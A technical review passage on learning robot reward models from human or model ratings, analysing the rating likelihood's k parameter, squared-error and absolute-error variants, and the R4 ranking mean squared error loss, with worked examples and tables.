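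As $k$ grows, the class boundaries sharpen, until a clip inside the correct class gets almost no gradient and a clip outside it gets a large one. The gradient pulling a clip towards the middle of an inner class is therefore largest at intermediate values of $k$. For a neutral clip at 0.6, again with three equal classes, the gradient is −0.03 at $k = 1$, −4.1 at $k = 30$ and −0.0003 at $k = 300$. Kharyal and colleagues criticise the rating likelihood for squeezing together clips of the same class. That criticism fits $k = 30$ well, but a very high $k$ would put almost no constraint on how neutral clips differ within their class.

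### Where each class is most probable

The gradient also explains why the lowest and highest classes are most probable at 0 and 1, and not at their midpoints as White and colleagues write. A class's probability can peak inside the range only where the gradient is zero, which requires $s_i$ to equal the weighted average. That average always lies strictly between the lowest and highest values of $s$, so the gradient is never zero for the lowest and highest classes, whatever the value of $k$.

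An inner class is most probable near its midpoint only if $k$ is large enough. In White and colleagues' illustration, with five equal classes and $k = 30$, the second-lowest class peaks at a return of 0.298, almost exactly at its midpoint of 0.3. The peak moves down as $k$ falls, and reaches 0 when $k$ is below about 3.5. At $k = 1$, training pushes the predicted returns of clips in the two lowest classes toward 0 and those of clips in the two highest toward 1. Only the middle class still peaks inside the range. Its probability at a return of 0.5 is 0.22, barely above the 0.20 of a random guess, compared with 0.62 at $k = 30$.

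Kharyal and colleagues make a similar mistake in proving that the person's true reward need not minimise the loss. They state that the loss is lowest when each return equals one of its class's boundaries or the midpoint. This is false for the second-lowest class at $k = 1$, where the loss is lowest at a return of 0, which is none of these. Their conclusion still holds, as an example with four clips shows. If the clips' true returns are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the rater calls the first two bad and the others good, a reward model that predicts 0, 0, 1 and 1 has a lower loss than the true reward.

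### The running example at four values of k

The table lists the mean loss of the swapped model (returns of 0, 1.0 and 0.6) and the narrow model (0, 0.1 and 0.2) at each value of k. Assigning equal probability to all three classes would give a mean loss of 1.099.

| Mean loss | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 1.083 | 0.974 | 1.133 | 2.81 |
| Narrow model | 1.074 | 0.882 | 0.185 | 0.005 |

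The narrow model, which has the right order, has the lower loss at every value of $k$, but the gap depends heavily on $k$. At $k = 1$ the two losses differ by less than 0.1. At $k = 10$ the swapped model already does worse than guessing, because it assigns high probability to two wrong answers.

Losses at different values of $k$ can't be used to compare the quality of reward models. The narrow model's loss falls from 0.882 to 0.005 as $k$ increases, even though its predictions stay the same. Choosing $k$ to minimize the training loss would therefore mean raising it without limit for any model that sorts the training clips correctly. Held-out ratings would be a safer guide, since a high $k$ gives each mistake on them a large loss.

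### How noisy a rater k describes

White and colleagues describe $k$ as modelling "human label noisiness", and Rose and colleagues call it a "confidence index". The second name is less likely to mislead, because a higher $k$ means less noise.

With two classes, the formula exactly describes a rater who perceives the clip's normalised return with a random error and answers "good" if the result is above the boundary. The error follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, and its standard deviation is $\pi/(k\sqrt 3)$, or about $1.8/k$. At $k = 30$, this is 6% of the distance between the worst and best clip. At $k = 1$, it is 181% of that distance, so the rater can hardly tell the worst clip from the best.

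Suppose the returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at 0.5. A rater with $k = 1$ puts 56% of the clips on the correct side of the boundary, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure is 86% for $k = 10$ and 95% for $k = 30$. As a literal description of people who have understood the task, 10 or 30 is far more believable than 1. If $k = 1$ still trains better agents, the reason must be its effect on training, such as the steadier gradients in the table above.

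The effect of a given $k$ depends on the number of classes. With $n$ classes of equal width, a clip at the midpoint of an inner class, or of either class when there are only two, has odds of $e^{k/n^2}$ for its own class over a neighbouring one. At $k = 30$, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 for two classes, 3.3 to 1 for five and 2.3 to 1 for six. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* keeps $k$ at 30 while it varies the number of classes from two to six, so its model of the rater becomes much less decisive as the scale becomes finer. To keep the same odds, $k$ would have to grow with the square of $n$, from 30 for two classes to 270 for six. Some loss of decisiveness is reasonable, because finer distinctions are harder, but the amount here is a by-product of fixing $k$. Comparisons between numbers of classes at a fixed $k$ therefore mix the effect of a finer scale with the effect of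 a less decisive rater model.

Psychometricians, who model answers to exams and questionnaires, have long used formulas of the same form. In the generalized partial credit model, the choice between two adjacent answer categories follows a logistic curve in the person's ability, and a discrimination parameter sets the curve's steepness (*Optimal Designs for the Generalized Partial Credit Model*, 2018). *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) places this model in a wider family built on comparisons of adjacent categories. In the rating likelihood, the clip's return replaces ability, the class boundary is the threshold, and the steepness is $k(B_{i+1} - B_{i-1})$.

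The steepness of the switch between two adjacent classes depends on their combined width. Under the model, raters are therefore less decisive between two narrow classes than between two wide ones, even at the same distance from the boundary. With boundaries at 0.1 and 0.2, the steepness is $0.2k$ for the switch from "bad" to "neutral" and $0.9k$ for the switch from "neutral" to "good". Real raters need not behave this way. The generalized partial credit model avoids this assumption by giving each pair of adjacent categories its own discrimination parameter.

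Psychometric models can also separate consistent raters from erratic ones. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) splits the logarithm of the discrimination into an item part and a rater part. A rater with a low value for the rater part gives different scores to people with similar traits. White and colleagues' formula for rating clips has a single $k$ for everyone. With a separate $k$ for each rater, a contradictory rating from an erratic person would change the reward model less than one from a consistent person.

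### Low k and remedies for noisy ratings

The assumed noise also affects how well other remedies work. Luu and colleagues tried label smoothing on a drawer-opening task, giving 90% of each clip's label weight to the chosen class and spreading the remaining 10% over all three classes. This did not help, and they suggest that the share of wrong labels is hard to estimate.

Their $k$ of 1 is another possible explanation. With three equal classes, that value caps every class's probability at about 0.43, so the model is far less certain than the smoothed label. Smoothing then weakens the pull on good and bad clips by about a tenth without changing its direction. At $k = 30$, smoothing would make a real difference by pushing bad clips up from 0 and good clips down from 1.

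The same reasoning makes it puzzling that Luu and colleagues got their largest improvement from replacing the cross-entropy with the mean absolute error. This replacement multiplies each clip's gradient by twice the probability of its rating. At $k = 1$, with three equal classes, those probabilities range only from 0.22 to 0.43, so the change alters the relative influence of two clips by at most a factor of two. Either that modest reweighting was enough, or their code used a larger $k$ than their printed formula, which has no coefficient and so implies $k = 1$.

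### The tuning study

Rose and colleagues tested $k$ on three simulated robots, with two and six rating classes. A program rated 1,000 clips for Walker and 2,000 each for Quadruped and Cheetah, using the true reward. The researchers also tried a second probability function, based on the distance between the return and the class midpoint $m_i = (B_i + B_{i+1})/2$:

$$Q'_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - m_i)^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - m_j)^2}}$$

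The table gives the reward that the trained agents earned per episode, with the reported spread, rounded to whole numbers.

| Function and k | Walker, n = 2 | Walker, n = 6 | Quadruped, n = 2 | Quadruped, n = 6 | Cheetah, n = 2 | Cheetah, n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.1 | 889 ± 28 | 915 ± 5 | 133 ± 30 | 228 ± 228 | 444 ± 29 | 403 ± 13 |
| Original, 0.5 | 891 ± 40 | 916 ± 3 | 178 ± 25 | 370 ± 114 | 372 ± 6 | 453 ± 23 |
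| Original, 1 | 923 ± 3 | 931 ± 9 | 149 ± 28 | 478 ± 138 | 481 ± 13 | 413 ± 25 |
| Original, 5 | 873 ± 2 | 914 ± 5 | 248 ± 93 | 474 ± 138 | 455 ± 27 | 324 ± 69 |
| Original, 10 | 839 ± 24 | 912 ± 1 | 197 ± 94 | 381 ± 192 | 427 ± 75 | 420 ± 29 |
| Midpoint, 0.1 | 911 ± 15 | 912 ± 3 | 194 ± 93 | 615 ± 164 | 354 ± 22 | 415 ± 13 |
| Midpoint, 0.5 | 917 ± 13 | 853 ± 15 | 131 ± 17 | 406 ± 173 | 370 ± 22 | 373 ± 14 |
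| Midpoint, 1 | 864 ± 22 | 912 ± 19 | 102 ± 24 | 560 ± 192 | 479 ± 84 | 428 ± 31 |
| Midpoint, 5 | 893 ± 12 | 941 ± 4 | 218 ± 70 | 446 ± 154 | 365 ± 26 | 393 ± 61 |
| Midpoint, 10 | 846 ± 20 | 928 ± 11 | 192 ± 26 | 196 ± 13 | 393 ± 49 | 397 ± 65 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that $k = 1$ is best in most cases and that unusually small or large values can hurt. Setting $k = 1$ gives the highest mean in six of the twelve columns, four of six for the original function and two of six for the midpoint function. If $k$ had no effect and the columns were independent, some value of $k$ would still give the highest mean in at least six columns about one time in ten.

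Many of the wins are also small. On Quadruped with six classes, the original function scored 478 at $k = 1$ and 474 at $k = 5$, with spreads of 138. On Walker with six classes, its score stayed between 912 and 931 across a hundredfold range of $k$. The clearest case for $k = 1$ is Walker with two classes, where the function scored 923 ± 3, against 873 ± 2 at $k = 5$. However, the spread at $k = 0.5$ is 40, so the spreads of 3 and 2 may be small by chance.

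Other settings seem to matter more than $k$. In the same paper's test of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, Walker with two classes and no dropout scored 564 ± 70. All five values of $k$ scored at least 839 in the table above, so some difference between the two experiments had a much larger effect than $k$. The researchers finally combined $k = 1$ with a 5% dropout rate and a different optimiser, activation function, learning rate and network size. This combination outperformed the original settings, but the improvement cannot be credited to $k$.

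### The midpoint function is nearly the same function

A little algebra connects the two functions. If a class has width $w_i = B_{i+1} - B_i$, then

$$(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1}) = (\tilde G - m_i)^2 - \frac{w_i^2}{4}$$

When all classes are equally wide, the last term is the same for each class and cancels, so the two functions give identical probabilities at the same $k$.

The two functions give different probabilities only when the class widths differ, which they usually do because the boundaries depend on the sorted returns. The midpoint function keeps the same steepness between neighbouring classes but moves the point where the higher class becomes more likely than the lower one. For example, with two classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and a boundary at 0.8, the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so "good" becomes more likely than "bad" at 0.65. A clip at 0.7 is on the "bad" side of the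 boundary, yet the midpoint function gives "good" the higher probability. As a result, the model may not put the right number of clips in each class.

Rose and colleagues found some practical support for the midpoint function on Cheetah, where they varied how strict the simulated rater was. The midpoint function did best with the same rater for both two and six classes, while the original function did best with a different rater for each number of classes. They judged the midpoint function more stable overall.

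At $k = 0.1$ the two functions should hardly differ, because the width term changes the log-odds between two classes by at most 0.025. The network receives almost the same gradients from both, unless the code differentiates through the boundaries. Yet on Quadruped with six classes, agents scored 228 with the original function and 615 with the midpoint function. Such a large gap suggests that chance accounts for much of the variation in the table, including the variation between values of $k$.

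The simulated raters made no mistakes, so the study also cannot show which $k$ suits a person who does. Rose and colleagues list the harm from mislabelled clips as an open question. Kharyal and colleagues tested the rating likelihood with wrong labels by moving 10% of the ratings in a pole-balancing task to a neighbouring class. The agents failed at the task, but the researchers do not report the $k$ they used, so it is unclear whether the agents would have succeeded with a different value.

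## Adding a squared-error term to the rating likelihood

Tuning $k$ changes how sharply the rating likelihood separates the classes, but the loss still treats ratings as category labels rather than quantities. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues train one reward model on both the rating likelihood and a squared error between the predicted return and a number derived from the rating. They argue that a person rating a clip both chooses a category and judges how far the clip falls from an internal standard, and that a classification loss captures only the choice of category.

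### Does the likelihood ignore distance?

Wu and colleagues object that cross-entropy penalises a wrong class without regard to how wrong it is, even though a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class. If the rater chose 3, the loss depends only on the probability of 3, not on whether the remaining probability is on 4 or on 1.

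The same is true of some recent robot reward models. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a vision-language model (which takes in images and text and generates text) learns to write a robot's progress as a number from 0 to 1. The usual training loss for generated text gives no credit for writing "0.7" rather than "0.1" when the right answer is "0.8".

The rating likelihood is different because a single predicted return determines all the class probabilities. Suppose there are five classes of equal width, numbered 0 to 4, and a person gives a clip a rating of 3. The table shows the loss when the clip's normalised return is in the middle of each class.

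| Class containing the return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at k = 30 | 11.07 | 5.28 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 1.47 |
| Loss at k = 1 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.44 |

At $k = 30$, the value Wu and colleagues use, the loss for placing the clip in class 1 is more than three times the loss for placing it in class 4. The same pattern holds for other boundaries and numbers of classes. With the boundaries fixed, the loss is a convex function of the return, so it rises more and more steeply as the return moves away from the value that minimizes it.

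The complaint still holds in part. At $k = 1$ the loss barely distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. At any $k$, the distances depend on the class boundaries and not on the numerical values of the labels, so if a rater does use equal steps, the likelihood cannot get this information from the numbers. With two classes there is only one distance, so the complaint does not apply.

Respecting the order of the classes doesn't require squared error. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use the ordered logit model, a standard tool in statistics. The rater perceives the return with some logistic noise and reports the class whose cut-points $\psi_c$ and $\psi_{c+1}$ enclose the result:

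$$P(c) = F\bigl(\psi_{c+1} - \hat G_\theta(\tau)\bigr) - F\bigl(\psi_c - \hat G_\theta(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the logistic function. The cut-points can be unevenly spaced, and Baur and colleagues stress that this is not equivalent to regression on the reward. Squared error adds a particular spacing and a fixed scale.

### From rating classes to target returns

To get a target for the regression, Wu and colleagues take a logarithm. For a clip of $T$ steps in class $c$, the target is

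$$y(\tau) = \ln\Bigl(1 + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(\tau)\Bigr) = \ln(1 + \alpha T c(\tau))$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The squared-error loss is then $L_{\text{reg}} = (\hat G_\theta(\tau) - y(\tau))^2$.

For a clip of 50 steps, classes 0 to 4 have targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33 and 4.62, so the gap between the two lowest classes is almost five times the next gap. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to compress large values and keep training stable, because their early clips come from an agent acting at random and mostly fall in the low classes. Although they chose it for optimisation, the spacing is as much an assumption about the rater as equal gaps would be, and no rater has confirmed it.

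The squared error complements the likelihood by fixing the scale and level of the returns, which the likelihood does not determine. This should help when a rater calls every clip bad, because the squared error then pulls all the returns towards 0 instead of singling one out.

The two losses can also conflict. With three classes and 50-step clips, the targets normalise to 0, 0.83 and 1, which puts "neutral" close to "good". A model that matches these targets exactly has a rating loss of 0.13 at $k = 30$, compared with 0.005 for evenly spaced returns. Kharyal and colleagues object that the rating likelihood discards differences within a class. Combining the losses does not answer this objection, because both tend to draw clips of the same class together.

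### Two learned weights

The full loss has two extra parameters, $\lambda_{\text{cls}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$, which training adjusts along with the reward model:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2} + \ln\lambda_{\text{cls}} + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}^2} + \ln\lambda_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the rating likelihood's cross-entropy. The scheme comes from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. They trained one network to estimate how far away each pixel of a street scene is and what kind of object it belongs to. The results depended heavily on how they weighted the two losses, and searching for good weights by hand was slow.

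For the regression, $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that squared error assumes. A noisier target gets a lower weight, and the term $\ln\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the assumed noise from growing so large that the data no longer affect the model. For the classification, Kendall and colleagues divide the inputs to the class probabilities by $\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2$, a temperature that makes the classes more equally probable when it is high. In the rating likelihood, this would be the same as dividing $k$ by $\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2$, so learning the temperature would amount to learning $k$.

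But the loss above uses an approximation, which Kendall and colleagues introduced for simplicity and which is exact only at a temperature of 1. It divides the whole cross-entropy by the temperature and leaves the class probabilities alone, so $k$ stays at 30. The difference can be large. In the running example, a true temperature of 3 would turn $k = 30$ into $k = 10$ and give the narrow model a loss of 0.185. Dividing its loss at $k = 30$ by three gives only 0.0016. (Kendall and colleagues have $1/\lambda^2$ for classification where Wu and colleagues have $1/(2\lambda^2)$, but the learned $\lambda$ absorbs the factor of two.)

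Setting the derivative with respect to each $\lambda$ to zero gives $\lambda^2$ equal to the corresponding loss. Each weighted loss is then exactly ½, and the total becomes

$$L = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(L_{\text{CE}}\,L_{\text{reg}}\bigr)$$

With fully adapted weights, training therefore minimises the product of the two losses, so a 10% cut in either loss has the same effect on the objective, whatever its units. With fixed weights, the units matter. With 50-step targets and a weight of ½ on each loss, the swapped model scores 4.11 and the narrow model 3.99, because their large squared errors obscure the difference in order. The products of their losses are much further apart, at 15.2 and 0.04.

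One weakness of the product is that if one loss gets close to zero on the training clips, its weight grows without limit, even if the model has merely overfitted. The weights measure only how small each loss currently is, although Wu and colleagues describe them as the model's confidence in each objective. In practice, the weights also lag behind the losses because gradient descent changes them gradually. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) proposes calculating the best weights directly for each batch instead.

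The noise interpretation is also weaker here than in Kendall and colleagues' original work, which multiplies the likelihoods of two separate measurements, a distance and an object label. Wu and colleagues compute the regression target from the rating itself, so multiplying the likelihoods counts the same rating twice. Baur and colleagues avoid this when they combine ratings with comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, because each likelihood covers its own data. The noise parameters of each likelihood determine how much its data counts.

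The combination may still work despite the double counting. *MultiDepth* (2019) reports an experiment that also applied regression and classification to a single quantity, the distance to objects in an image. Learned loss weights did better than hand-tuned ones, which did much better than equal ones.

### Six tasks and no human raters

In the experiments, a program rather than a human produced the ratings from the true reward, using class boundaries that the researchers set by hand for each task. It rated 2,000 clips for each configuration, all from early in training. The researchers tested two to six classes on six simulated control tasks and ran each of the 30 combinations ten times for 4 million steps.

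The ablation compares four versions of the method: the likelihood alone, squared error alone, both with fixed weights of ½, and both with learned weights. The single-loss versions keep their $\lambda$, which changes the size of the training steps but not which reward model is best. The likelihood-only version should therefore perform much like the original method of White and colleagues.

| Task | State / action dimensions | Versions reported to beat learned weights |
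|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 5 / 1 | Equal weights or squared error alone, with 2 or 4 classes |
| Ball-in-cup | 8 / 2 | None |
| Finger-spin | 12 / 2 | None |
| HalfCheetah | 17 / 6 | None |
| Walker | 24 / 6 | Equal weights or squared error alone, with 2 or 4 classes |
| Quadruped | 78 / 12 | None |

Wu and colleagues describe the exceptions in one ambiguous sentence. It may mean that equal weights beat the learned combination on one task and squared error alone beat it on the other, or that both beat it on both tasks. Squared error alone therefore did better than the learned combination in one to four of the 30 cases, by margins they call minimal. They name no case in which the likelihood alone beat the learned combination, which implies that squared error alone also beat the likelihood alone in those cases.

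For the rest, the paper plots the returns but does not give the numbers, and its text does not rank the two single-loss versions. The ablation directly compares the two objectives on trajectory ratings, but Wu and colleagues conclude from it that using both is better. They write that each loss may do well alone in isolated cases, but that weighting the two equally generally works better.

With two classes, there is only one distance between classes, so better use of the distances cannot explain any advantage from the squared-error term. A more likely explanation is that at $k = 30$, a clip well inside the right class gets almost no gradient from the likelihood, while the squared error keeps pulling it towards its target. If so, a lower $k$ might have achieved some of the same improvement, but Wu and colleagues did not vary $k$. They also tried only one pair of fixed weights and one way of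 turning ratings into targets.

They report that, with a suitable number of classes, agents trained with the combined method outperformed agents trained on the true reward on every task. This result partly reflects selection, because the learned reward was tried with five class counts on each task and only the best was compared with the true reward. The ratings also came from a program that applies fixed thresholds, so they can't show whether people mix categories and distances when they rate.

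### Absolute error and ratings from models

Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with mean absolute error to limit the effect of mistakes in Gemini's ratings. This error compares the class probabilities with the chosen label, so it isn't regression on the ratings, which would compare the return with a numerical target. If a clip is rated "good", moving probability from "neutral" to "bad" leaves the error unchanged.

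Gemini first described what it saw in an image or series of images, then rated it. When Luu and colleagues had it rate the same successful trajectories ten times, its ratings varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Its "good" and "bad" ratings matched the actual success or failure at that moment 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, but only 65% of the time for opening a drawer and 67% for putting a football in a goal. On the drawer task, its ratings were less consistent with two or four classes than with three, and it sometimes rated an open drawer as bad.

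The case for absolute error rests on a proof by Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and each of the other $n-1$ classes is then equally likely. Let $\ell(i)$ be the loss if the label is $i$, and $c$ the correct class. If the losses for all $n$ labels always add up to the same constant, the expected loss under noise is

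$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(c) + \frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne c}\ell(i) = \Bigl(1-\frac{\eta n}{n-1}\Bigr)\ell(c) + \text{constant}$$

The noise shrinks the loss and shifts it by a constant, so the best model stays the same as long as the noise rate $\eta$ is below $(n-1)/n$. With three classes, this means less than two thirds of the labels can be wrong. Absolute error meets the condition because its losses over all $n$ possible labels always add up to $2n-2$. Cross-entropy and squared error between the probabilities and the label do not meet it.

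Ghosh and colleagues tested all three losses on six image and text datasets. On handwritten digits with 60% of the labels corrupted, accuracy was 98% with absolute error, 98% with squared error and 59% with cross-entropy. On newsgroup posts at the same noise level, accuracy was 73% with absolute error, 63% with squared error and 64% with cross-entropy, so squared error was not consistently robust. On clean news articles, absolute error reached 87% accuracy, compared with 91% for cross-entropy, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that it trains slowly because its gradient can become very small. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for modifying other losses to meet the condition.

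The proof applies only loosely to the rating likelihood, because Gemini's mistakes may not be spread evenly over the wrong classes, and because the class boundaries depend on the noisy ratings, so errors also change the probabilities. Balancing the batches can make the noise worse. Suppose 90 of 100 clips are bad and 10 are good, and a fifth of the ratings in each group are wrong. Then 26 clips are rated good, but 18 of them are bad. If half of each batch comes from clips rated good, the share of wrong ratings in the batch rises from 20% to 36%.

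How closely cross-entropy meets the condition depends on $k$. With three equal classes at $k = 1$, the cross-entropy losses for the three possible ratings add up to between 3.30 and 3.41, whatever the clip's return, so the sum is nearly constant, as the condition requires. At $k = 30$ the sum ranges from 6.9 to 26.7. The theory therefore predicts little benefit from absolute error at $k = 1$, which is another hint that Luu and colleagues, who built on White and colleagues' code, used a larger $k$ than their formula implies.

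Luu and colleagues also tried absolute error with the method that asks Gemini for comparisons, but it helped only slightly. They suspect that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem there than wrong answers. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that the scores of robot reward models often conflict with pairwise preferences, which makes it risky to derive one from the other.

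## Ranking mean squared error

Squared error on ratings needs a numerical target for every class, and these targets fix a spacing between classes that no rater has confirmed. Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), which Kharyal and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, keeps the squared error but drops the targets for the returns. It trains the reward model on the ranking mean squared error (rMSE) between the clips' soft ranks and their ratings.

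### One training step

R4 first groups the rated clips by class. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw one clip at random from each of the $n$ classes.
2. Add up the discounted rewards that the model predicts for each clip.
3. Rank these returns from 0 (lowest) to $n-1$ (highest), using a smooth approximation.
4. Average the squared differences between the ranks $\hat R_\theta$ and the ratings $c$.

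$$L_{\text{rMSE}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\hat R_\theta(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\bigr)^2$$

One draw gives a noisy gradient, so Kharyal and colleagues make 64 draws and average their losses before they update the network.

Each draw contains one clip from every class, so its ratings are the numbers 0 to $n-1$ without ties. Exact ranks are the same numbers in some order, so they can always match the ratings perfectly. In the running example, the swapped model ranks clips A, B and C as 0, 2 and 1, and its loss with exact ranks is 2/3. The narrow model ranks them correctly and has zero loss.

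With exact ranks, the loss is a rescaled version of Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree:

$$L_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{(n^2-1)(1-\rho)}{6}$$

Minimising it therefore maximises the average rank correlation between returns and ratings. The swapped model's correlation of 0.5 gives the 2/3 above.

The draws also balance the classes. If a rater calls 60 clips bad and one clip good, the good clip appears in every draw and each bad clip in one draw out of 60. Luu and colleagues had to add such balancing to the rating likelihood by hand. The drawback is that mistaken ratings in a rare class also gain influence, so if the rater pressed the wrong key for that one good clip, the mistake enters every draw.

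R4 has no class boundaries, so a rater can add or merge classes partway through. An empty class does little harm. For example, if a draw has ratings of 0, 1 and 3, the ranks 0, 1 and 2 can't match them all, but the correct order still has the lowest loss.

### Soft ranks

Exact ranks are useless for gradient descent because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. A small change in a clip's return doesn't change its rank until the return passes another clip's, and then the rank jumps.

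Kharyal and colleagues therefore use an operator called FastSoftSort. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a paper on software for differentiable sorting and similar operations, explains it geometrically. Three clips have six possible lists of ranks, such as (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Plotted as points, they are the corners of a hexagon, which is the three-item case of a shape called a permutahedron. The operator divides the returns by a constant $\varepsilon$, the ranking strength, and finds the point of the hexagon nearest to the result. That point gives the ranks, which are exact at a corner and fractional elsewhere. The computation takes time proportional to $n\log n$, like ordinary sorting.

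All ranks are exact when neighbouring returns are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. Clips whose returns are closer than that share the positions they occupy. Each gets the average of those positions, plus the difference between its return and the group's average return (its return minus the average) divided by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the swapped model's clip A has the exact rank 0. Clips B and C, with returns of 1.0 and 0.6, share positions 1 and 2 and get ranks of 1.9 and 1.1.

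To support the assumption of exact ranks, Kharyal and colleagues print the operator's output for lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100, with $\varepsilon = 0.065$. The ranks are exact in most cases, but the test is easy because neighbouring numbers in such lists are about 9 apart on average, or 140 times $\varepsilon$. In the main experiments $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the returns of an untrained network need not be that far apart. The researchers also varied $\varepsilon$ between 0.065 and 1 on a pole-balancing task, where 83% of the runs learned a successful policy.

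### The ranking strength as a temperature

The effect of $\varepsilon$ on training follows from the operator's definition, although the algebra below is worked out afresh and does not appear in the R4 paper. Take two classes, and let $g$ be the return of the better-rated clip minus that of the other. Let $t$ be $g/\varepsilon$, cut off at −1 and 1. The soft ranks are then $(1+t)/2$ for the better-rated clip and $(1-t)/2$ for the other, and the loss is

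$$L_{\text{rMSE}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1-t)^2$$

The loss is 0 once the gap reaches $\varepsilon$ in the right direction and 1 once it reaches $\varepsilon$ in the wrong direction. It is flat beyond both points, so a badly misordered pair gives no gradient. The Bradley-Terry likelihood gives these pairs the largest gradients. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the gap.

| Gap in favour of the better-rated clip | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
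|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| rMSE, two classes, ε = 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under rMSE, the magnitude of the gradient grows as the order gets worse, then drops abruptly to zero at a gap of −1. With more classes, the gradient is also zero if all the returns in a draw are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, even when their order is completely reversed.

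A large $\varepsilon$ avoids this. When $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the differences between returns, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Bigl(\frac{\hat G_\theta(\tau_i) - \bar G}{\varepsilon} - \bigl(c(\tau_i) - \bar c\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

where $\bar G$ and $\bar c$ are the averages over the draw. This is ordinary least squares on centred returns, with targets spaced $\varepsilon$ apart. In every case the loss depends on the returns only through $\hat G_\theta/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ is the same as doubling every reward. The ranking strength therefore acts like a temperature, the inverse of the role that $\beta$ plays for pairs.

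The running example shows the consequences.

| Loss | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.540 | 0.667 |
| Narrow model | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.427 | 0 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the swapped model has a lower loss than the narrow model despite its wrong order, as it did under RMSE and under Bradley-Terry with $\beta = 1$. The two losses are equal at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.61. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ranks are exact and the narrow model has the lower loss. But the swapped model then has no gradient, because its returns are at least 0.4 apart, so training couldn't correct its order. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the gradient pushes C up and the other two down, as correcting the order requires.

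R4's theory assumes exact ranks, but its training requires inexact ones. Starting with a large $\varepsilon$ and lowering it during training might give inexact ranks early and nearly exact ones later, but Kharyal and colleagues list a single value.

A network that can freely enlarge its rewards can also remove the narrow model's loss at $\varepsilon = 1$ by multiplying that model's rewards by ten. The networks in the experiments on recorded data could do this, but those that learned alongside the agent could not do so freely, because their outputs lay between −1 and 1 and the loss included a penalty on large rewards. With outputs in this range, as in Xie and colleagues' networks, a single step can change a clip's return by at most 2, so an event that lasts one step can separate clips into three classes with exact ranks, but not four.

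R4 removes the worst fault of squared error on ratings. For the rater who privately values three clips at 0, 1 and 10 but rates them 0, 1 and 2, a reward model that reproduces the private values has an rMSE of zero at $\varepsilon = 1$.

The loss permits uneven spacing, but the ratings still contain no information about it. Suppose the model can adjust each clip's return separately and starts with all of them at zero. Gradient descent then moves the returns apart in proportion to the ratings, towards a solution in which neighbouring classes are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart. For $\varepsilon = 1$ this is the least-squares solution, up to an added constant. Clips in the same class also end with the same return, because they have the same gradient. Kharyal and colleagues list as an advantage of R4 that it preserves differences within a class. The loss does allow such differences, but they have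 to come from how the network generalises.

### "Complete and minimal"

Kharyal and colleagues prove that rMSE has a "complete and minimal" solution set, and they say no earlier objective for ratings has this guarantee. The proof assumes that the ratings come from a fixed true reward function without randomness, that the network can represent this function, and that the ranks are exact. It also assumes that each class covers its own range of true returns, so every clip in a higher class is better than every clip in a lower one.

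Completeness means that a reward function minimises the loss if the network can represent it and it puts every clip above all clips in lower classes. The fit therefore cannot rule out the true reward function. Minimality means that no other function minimises the loss.

In any draw, the ratings are 0 to $n-1$ in order. The loss is zero exactly when every clip's rank equals its rating, which happens exactly when the model orders the clips correctly. Since any clip can appear in a draw with any clip from another class, zero loss on all draws means that the model orders all such pairs correctly.

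The property in the theorem isn't unique to rMSE, since a plain count of misordered pairs also has it. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the many solutions training will find, and different solutions can lead to different agents.

A second theorem allows soft ranks that differ from the exact ones by up to $\delta$, provided that

$$\delta < \frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2}$$

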